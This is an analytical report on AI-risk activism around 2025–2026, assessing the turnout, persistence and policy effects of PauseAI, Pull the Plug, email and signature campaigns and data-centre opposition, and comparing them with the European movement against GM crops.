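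The Swiss solidarity movement suggests that people can stay active for years without a grievance of their own, since its members campaigned for people far away. But the hardship they campaigned against was already happening, and they had photographs, reports and occasional victories to sustain them. Volunteers who fear a future catastrophe have to rely more on arguments and forecasts. They may need smaller achievements, such as a first meeting with a politician, to feel they are making progress.

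AI-risk groups also have no fixed date for an annual protest. People who enjoyed the march in Hong Kong on 1 July 2017 knew when the next one would be, and Tea Party supporters could expect another rally on tax day. AI protests tend to follow summits, product launches and alarming news, so a newcomer may wait months without knowing when the next one will be. Marching on the same date every year would cost almost nothing and make retention easier to measure, because organisers could ask the same people each year whether they had come.

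The Tea Party's effect on votes is the finding least likely to carry over to the AI risk movement. The Tea Party had hundreds of thousands of protesters on its first big day and a major party ready to benefit from them, whereas the London march in February drew about 300 people. Americans in both parties also worry about AI, although Democrats worry more. A voter persuaded by a rally to care about extinction may find that neither candidate says much about it.

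The most awkward difference may be how much time people think they have. The activists Passy and Giugni studied fitted their cause into long careers and family lives, but some people who fear AI think only a few years are left. Laiba Rehman has put her degree on hold for that reason. Planning for twenty years makes little sense if she is right that only two remain, but if the danger takes longer to arrive, her movement will need people in 2035 who didn't give up everything else in 2026.

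## What AI-risk groups have done politically, and whether it has lasted

AI-risk groups have campaigned since 2023 through marches, open letters, conferences and mass emails. Organisers mostly report how many people came or how many messages they sent. Those totals can't show whether the same people acted again, whether the group outlived the event, or whether anyone in power changed a decision. How long a group lasts also doesn't show whether it succeeded, since it may disband after winning the law it wanted or meet for ten years without changing anything.

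### Protests

PauseAI UK's protests in London form the longest series. The only people at the first were its organiser, Alistair Stewart, and Joseph Miller, who now directs the chapter (Foot, 2026, *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*). A reporter from Transformer attended the February 2026 march. *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026) gives an attendance figure for the latest protest, on 21 November, but doesn't say who counted. An Albanian-language report from the news agency Anadolu, *Rreziku i zhdukjes njerëzore*, is vaguer about attendance.

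| Date | Attendance | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2 | Miller, quoted by Foot |
| Summer 2025 | A few dozen | Transformer |
| February 2026 | About 300 at the peak; 500 over the whole day, according to an organiser | Transformer |
| November 2026 | About 1,000, or "hundreds" | Mills; Anadolu |

The two November reports are compatible if, say, 900 people came. The protests have clearly grown, but the speed is uncertain. In the first half of 2026 PauseAI UK estimated that attendance was doubling about every seven months. At that rate, 300 people in February would become about 700 in November. One of the chapter's hopeful scenarios ends with a million people marching in Westminster. Growing from 1,000 to a million at the same pace would take ten doublings, or almost six years. The chapter expects an AI catastrophe short of extinction to bring people out much sooner, but that turnout would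 be due mostly to the catastrophe rather than to the chapter's organizing.

Nobody has published how many marchers returned for a later protest. PauseAI UK says that it and its partner, Pull the Plug, were equally represented at the February march, so about 150 people at the peak were there with PauseAI. If all of them returned in November, they made up about 15% of the crowd of 1,000, but the reported attendance doesn't show whether any did. Organisers could find out by asking on the sign-up form which earlier protests people had attended.

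It is easier to tell whether the groups survived. Frieda Lurken, who helped start Extinction Rebellion, and Harry Atkinson, a former film story editor, set up Pull the Plug at the end of 2025. It was still active a year later. Pull the Plug's *Let People Control AI* advertised a London group meeting on 2 December 2026 to make placards for a march three days later. Murden (2026) reports in *Hundreds march against the machines in demonstration against Big Tech* that hundreds of people joined the march.

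Both groups that organised the February march were therefore still active nine months later. They held their big autumn marches separately, two weeks apart, which may mean their alliance had weakened. Pull the Plug organised the December march with Extinction Rebellion.

Protests in San Francisco have stayed smaller, even though the leading AI companies are nearby. A March 2026 rally outside Anthropic's office drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. On 17 September, about two dozen people protested outside Dreamforce, a large technology conference (Torrez, 2026, *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*).

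That number was surprisingly low, because public interest had just surged after Jacob Coxon's resignation. Foot reports that tens of thousands of people in Britain signed up to PauseAI UK's campaign within days. That means at least 20,000 people, so even if all 1,000 people at the November march had signed up, they made up at most one in twenty of those who did. Many of the others may live far from London, and Foot doesn't explain what signing up involved.

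The largest coalition so far planned a national walkout in the United States for 20 October. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists 18 partner organisations, including Humans in Control, the Women's March and National Nurses United. KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026) covered the rally outside OpenAI's headquarters that day. Skai.gr's *«Φρένο» στην κούρσα της AI ζητούν διαδηλωτές έξω από την OpenAI* (2026) reported that protesters were outside OpenAI again by mid-November. There seems to be no reliable national attendance figure for the walkout, and no count of the people who attended both protests at OpenAI.

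No government or company is known to have changed a decision because of one of these marches. Political statements that coincide with a protest may also have other causes. On 15 September, the day PauseAI UK demonstrated outside Downing Street, the prime minister's deputy, Louise Haigh, said in Brighton that the government should "heed the warnings" about AI. She was referring to warnings from people who develop the technology.

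### The letter to Google DeepMind

PauseAI UK's open letter of August 2025 is the closest thing to a documented case of a group changing a decision. The letter, signed by 63 British politicians, accused Google DeepMind of breaking its safety commitments. In its article about the letter, TIME established that the company had not let the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, test its Gemini 2.5 Pro model before release. A couple of months later, Google gave the institute early access to its next major model, Gemini 3 Pro.

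PauseAI UK points to this sequence without claiming outright that the letter led Google to share the new model. The letter may have helped, since a company that wants good relations with the government has reason to avoid a second embarrassing story. But Google might have planned to share the model anyway, or the institute might have pressed for access privately. The best evidence would be testimony from someone involved in the decision. Without it, it would help to know whether companies that received no letter also gave the institute more access that autumn.

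The letter did lead some signatories to act again. In December 2025 several spoke in a parliamentary debate on AI safety that PauseAI UK had proposed and helped to organise. The chapter sent every member of parliament a briefing and drafted some of the speeches. The signatories' participation is better evidence of continued involvement than any attendance figure, although they were politicians, not volunteers.

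The debate took place in Westminster Hall, where members discuss a subject and a minister replies, but nobody votes on a law. PauseAI UK hoped to use its new contacts to amend a cyber security bill so that the AI Security Institute would hear about attacks that use AI in novel ways. By mid-2026 the group was still looking for politicians to introduce the amendment. It was also building a coalition for a law that would make AI companies liable for harm.

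### The conference in the European Parliament

In February 2026 PauseAI and the Czech member Ondřej Kolář hosted a public conference in the European Parliament. Stuart Russell, who wrote a leading AI textbook, gave the main speech, and the panellists came from four political families. Eight members of the Parliament attended, about 1% of the total.

PauseAI's main political result was a suggestion by Brando Benifei, one of the two MEPs who steered the EU's AI Act through the Parliament. He proposed extending the act's code of practice so that it could restrict development once AI passed certain capability levels. His experience made the suggestion valuable, but it did not change the code.

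PauseAI UK says several people who attended have since met their own representatives in the Parliament. These meetings count as further action, but "several" could mean four or fifteen of the roughly eighty volunteers who came to Brussels. The volunteers had also just spent two days training as campaigners, so the conference may have made little difference to what they did next.

### Coordinated campaigns and mass emails

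PauseAI's first federation-wide campaign targeted an international AI summit in India in early 2026. Twelve chapters took part, and supporters sent thousands of emails to politicians in fourteen countries. PauseAI had no participation figures before this campaign, so it can't compare 2026 with earlier years or tell whether the people who sent emails had taken action before.

PauseAI has published the number of emails sent, but not the number of people who sent them. Its French chapter estimates that supporters sent more than 1,000 emails in the next campaign, which was about jobs. If each person wrote to five politicians, about 200 people took part. PauseAI's email tool could presumably show how many of them had also written about the summit in India.

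There is clearer evidence of persistence among chapters. Several ran the jobs campaign within months of the first campaign. The French chapter also held demonstrations in three cities, recruited six partner organisations and asked candidates in municipal elections to sign AI safety pledges. Campaigners can later check whether the winners kept their pledges, but town councils have very little power over the development of advanced AI. The German chapter says it has briefed more than 40 members of the national parliament, who have much more power over AI development.

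MicroCommit, a website run by Torchbearer Community, gives its users small tasks. Torchbearer Community's *Our impact* reports more than 1,500 users, who have reviewed 8,500 requests for action. It also reports 140,000 messages to lawmakers, a joint figure with the British campaign organisation ControlAI.

Many of the messages in the last figure probably came through ControlAI's own campaigns, from people who never used MicroCommit. If MicroCommit's users had sent them all, each would have sent more than 90, or about 16 for every request reviewed.

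The 8,500 requests are more informative. They average between five and six per user, so at least some people returned. But a few enthusiasts could account for most of them. If 150 users had reviewed 40 requests each, the other 1,350 would have averaged fewer than two. Users may also have reviewed requests without carrying them out. MicroCommit could show whether people keep acting better than any march organiser could, by publishing the share of users who completed a task in their first month and another six months later.

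None of the groups running these email campaigns has reported changing a law. The local group that has come closest is probably PauseAI Phoenix, whose founder says an Arizona state representative drafted a bill on AI transparency after meeting them.

### Team Human and the signature drives

Some campaigns try to show public concern without building groups. Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI* asks visitors to sign a two-sentence statement calling for "a global slowdown through international agreements". Online video makers lead the campaign, including Mark Rober, a science presenter with 83 million subscribers. The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, promised to deliver the signatures to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels in the autumn of 2026. Team Human asks for each signer's postal code so that it can also send the signature to their representative.

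Team Human says its creators have more than 300 million subscribers between them, a reach no local group could match. Many people subscribe to several of the channels, so the audience is smaller than that. Even if it were 100 million and only one person in a thousand signed, the campaign would collect 100,000 names, 100 times the highest turnout estimate for PauseAI UK's November march.

That calculation is hypothetical, because Team Human advertises its number of subscribers rather than signatures. The signers also have no group to keep them together. The campaign collects email addresses and shows each new signer a page of further actions, so it could find out how many take another action, but without that figure a signature is evidence only that someone acted once.

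It is too early to say whether the statement will affect any decision. In a second campaign, *Say No To Reckless AI*, Ekō hopes to collect a million signatures and plans to deliver them to lawmakers, regulators and technology executives. Politicians may notice that many signatures but give them less weight because signing takes little effort.

Signature drives and local groups could help each other. If Team Human told signers in Phoenix about the PauseAI group there, the group could recruit people who already agreed with it, though it would need enough volunteers to welcome them.

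### Campaigns against data centres

The campaigns with the most victories in this period have been against data centres, the huge buildings full of computers that AI companies need. Residents across the United States have organised against them, usually over electricity, water and land rather than extinction. The target is close to home, the developer needs permission to build, and local officials can refuse it.

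Most of the figures come from Data Center Watch, a project of the AI intelligence company 10a Labs. It sells detailed reports on opposition to data centres, so it has some commercial interest in the subject seeming important.

| | First quarter of 2026 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Opposition groups | 833 | 843 |
| Projects blocked or delayed | 75 | 45 |
| Estimated value of those projects | $130 billion | $68 billion |

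Stan's *Grassroots groups blocked 75 data center projects worth $130 billion* (2026) gives the first number of groups, and TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) gives the second-quarter figures. The groups are spread across 49 states. They number about six times the active entries in AISafety.com's worldwide directory of local groups, although the two lists use different definitions.

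Most of these groups are young. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* reports that their number more than doubled in the first three months of the year, so more than half of the 833 joined the list after the end of 2025. Most of those had probably existed for less than a year by December 2026, though some may have formed earlier and gone unnoticed.

Nobody seems to have measured how long the groups last. The rise in Data Center Watch's count from 833 to 843 that spring could mean that only ten new groups formed, or that a hundred formed and ninety closed. If Data Center Watch leaves closed groups on its list, the total wouldn't reflect closures. To show how long groups last, it would have to publish the dates on which each one was first and last active.

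A group can succeed without lasting, as when twenty neighbours stop a project they oppose and then go back to their ordinary lives. But AI-risk campaigners want lasting international controls, so a group that disappears after one victory is much less useful to them.

The data-centre groups do much better at changing decisions. In June 2026, New York adopted a statewide moratorium on new "hyperscale", or very large, data centres. *The data center backlash that's uniting America* (Engelfried, 2026) presents it as part of a movement that wins in both Democratic and Republican areas. Cleveland's city council approved a temporary pause on new standalone data centres (Data Center Watch, 2026, *Briefing 09/24/2026*). Maine came within one vote in its House of adopting a data-centre ban before New York did.

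The dollar totals are less certain evidence. They combine projects that opponents stopped with projects they only delayed, and a developer may build the same project in the next county. Developers also tend to announce planned investments at their most ambitious size. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) reports that cancellations doubled in the third quarter and an estimated $64 billion of investment halted. That figure may not be comparable with the earlier ones, since a cancellation is more final than a delay.

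Some victories may not last. TechRadar's *59% of American oppose AI data centers being built in their community* reports that developers are fighting back and have started to win. A moratorium can also expire once officials have written new rules, allowing construction to resume.

It is also unclear how much these victories reduce the risk of catastrophe. Local opposition might slow the development of advanced AI if it made computing power scarcer everywhere, but not if companies just build where they face less opposition. PauseAI has avoided identifying itself with the data-centre campaigns, partly because it doesn't want to seem opposed to technology in general. The separation isn't complete, however. Global Action Plan, which supported the February march in London, coordinated protests against British data centres the same weekend, according to Transformer.

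### Whether politicians need to see voters

Supporters of activism argue that many politicians already accept the warnings but find it too politically risky to act on them. PauseAI cites Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, who it says agreed with its position at the February conference but asked for more public support. A politician in her position would be opposing a rich industry over an issue her voters never mention. If hundreds of them wrote to her and seemed likely to remember her answer at the next election, she could justify it more easily.

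The argument makes sense, but one politician's remark is weak evidence for it. Asking for more public support is also a polite way to decline. It would be more convincing to find politicians who had privately agreed, and compare the actions of those who then heard from many constituents with the actions of those who didn't.

PauseAI relies on the sociologist Charles Tilly's account, in which politicians take a movement seriously when its supporters seem worthy, united, numerous and committed. An email that takes less than a minute to send adds to the numbers but shows little commitment. Twenty constituents who come to a politician's office show much more, and PauseAI UK hopes eventually to have twenty volunteers in every constituency.

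Its model is the American sugar industry. One politician who had threatened the industry's interests recalled five weeks of phone calls from people who made pumps, plugs or boxes for sugar producers. The example shows how effective a small, organised minority can be. But those callers were defending their jobs, and most people who worry about AI have no such immediate stake.

The data-centre campaigns are better evidence that visible voters matter. A 59% majority opposed having a data centre nearby, but this didn't stop any projects until residents organised. However, the developers needed permits from officials whom the residents could vote out. City councils can't refuse an AI company permission to train a more powerful model, and the international treaty PauseAI wants would require agreement between governments that answer to different voters or to none.

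Sceptics conclude that public opinion has little influence over advanced AI. One of their better examples comes from PauseAI itself, which acknowledges that countries agreed moratoria on human cloning without a strong popular movement. PauseAI replies that AI is different because companies and governments have much more to gain from continuing to develop it. That is a reasonable answer, but it also implies that a movement for a pause would face much stronger opposition.

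The events of 2026 also support the sceptics. Coxon's resignation did more in a week to spread the fear of extinction than three years of protests had. Team Human notes that the heads of four leading AI companies now publicly favour a slowdown and that more than 1,300 of their employees have asked governments to make one possible. These people had expertise or power inside the industry, and there is little sign that marches persuaded them.

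A supporter could answer that people who heard the warnings had a group to join, since PauseAI UK already had a name, a website and experienced organisers when the surge came. Whether this mattered depends on how many of the September sign-ups stayed active. PauseAI UK could check this by counting how many had attended a meeting or written to a politician by the following spring.

Alex McCoy, who works for the advocacy group Humans First, makes a more practical case in Transformer. He expects Congress to pass AI laws one way or another, and thinks they will reflect the wishes of whichever groups get involved. The industry is already involved through Leading the Future, a network of political funds backed by investors and AI executives. By spring 2026 the network had reported raising more than $75 million, more than a hundred times what PauseAI had spent in its first three years. Volunteers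 can't match that money, although the industry can't simply buy votes with it.

### Credibility and drift

Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, accepts that Congress may act but doubts that a popular movement would improve the result. He thinks the field's main assets are the credibility of its experts and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a badly run movement could damage both.

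An incident reported in Transformer shows how this could happen. The Center for AI Safety hired John Sherman, a former television producer, to lead its public engagement. It parted ways with him just over two weeks later, after clips surfaced of him telling podcast listeners that the right reaction to the AI race was to burn down the labs. He later said he regretted the wording. A careless remark does more damage coming from a public spokesman than from a researcher at a private meeting, because it can embarrass the whole field. The attack on Sam Altman's home, described earlier, created a similar problem for campaigners who had condemned violence.

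Some evidence suggests that groups can protest and remain credible. PauseAI had been protesting for two years when 63 British politicians signed its letter, and for almost three when Russell spoke at its conference. These people may have been unusually sympathetic, however, and nobody knows how many others refused to work with PauseAI because of its protests. Staying away from the public also has drawbacks. In a survey of 17 prominent AI safety experts about the field's mistakes, one of the main complaints was that the field was too insular.

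Leicht also worries that a movement that takes up everyone's complaints about AI might win protections for children or limits on data centres and forget about extinction. The supporters interviewed by Transformer see such issues as a starting point. Sherman says campaigners have to "take side roads to get to the destination". Extinction already ranks last among the public's concerns about AI.

The marches of 2026 offer evidence for both sides. Pull The Plug promoted its December march with warnings about misinformation, surveillance, copyright and the environment. Someone could agree with all of these warnings and still support building superintelligence if its makers paid artists and used clean energy. The partners in the October walkout also had causes ranging from healthcare to immigration, but they united behind a demand to freeze AI. Irreplaceable advertised that walkout with a researcher's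 warning that AI could kill everyone.

So a broad coalition can adopt the extinction campaigners' demand, at least for a day. Whether it keeps that demand will become clear when politicians offer a compromise, such as compensation for workers but no limit on what companies may build. If most of the partners accept, the extinction campaigners will have helped to build a movement that can continue without them. Several of the walkout's partners campaign mainly on the left, which could also make it harder to win Republican support for a pause.

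### The precedent of genetically modified crops

Supporters often look for an earlier movement that stopped a profitable technology. In *Go Mobilize? Lessons from GM Protests for Pausing AI* (2023), Charlie Harrison studied one such movement, the European campaign against genetically modified (GM) crops in the late 1990s. Scientists alter the genes of these crops to make them resist pests or weedkillers. The campaigners had much less money than companies such as Monsanto, and the American government supported the industry. Even so, the European Union approved no new GM crops between late 1998 and 2004.

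This is good evidence that a movement can defeat a powerful industry within a few years, but much weaker evidence of how often that happens, because Harrison chose a case in which the campaigners won. To estimate the odds, someone would have to list many attempts to stop a technology, including forgotten ones, before looking at how they ended.

It is also hard to separate the effect of the protests from that of other events. In 1996, after years of reassuring the public, the British government admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from infected beef. This gave Europeans a new reason to distrust experts who said a new kind of food was safe. The AI incidents of 2026 may have had a similar effect, but campaigners can't arrange such events.

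The sociologist Rachel Schurman gives another reason for the movement's success in *Fighting "Frankenfoods"* (2004). Europe's supermarkets competed fiercely for customers and cared about their reputations, which made the food industry vulnerable. When shoppers objected to GM ingredients, a supermarket could remove them at little cost and advertise the fact. AI companies are harder to pressure in this way, because many people who worry about AI would have to give up something useful to boycott it.

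The campaigners also had a legal advantage. A company needed official approval before it could sell a new GM crop in the European Union, so a handful of national governments could stop the process by withholding support. A pause on AI would generally need new laws. The American data-centre campaigns resemble the GM case more closely, since they also try to stop officials from granting permission a company needs.

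Major scientific reviews have since found no evidence that approved GM foods are more dangerous to eat than conventional ones. The popular movement against GM foods won a moratorium even though its most frightening claims about food were poorly supported, so sceptics can argue that its success is weak evidence of whether the public will demand the right policy on AI.

The GM moratorium also applied only in Europe. Farmers in the United States, Brazil and Argentina kept planting GM crops, and Europe imported large amounts of GM soya as animal feed. The moratorium could still benefit European shoppers who wanted to avoid GM food, but people who fear that advanced AI will escape human control gain much less from a pause in their own country if the rest of the world carries on developing it.
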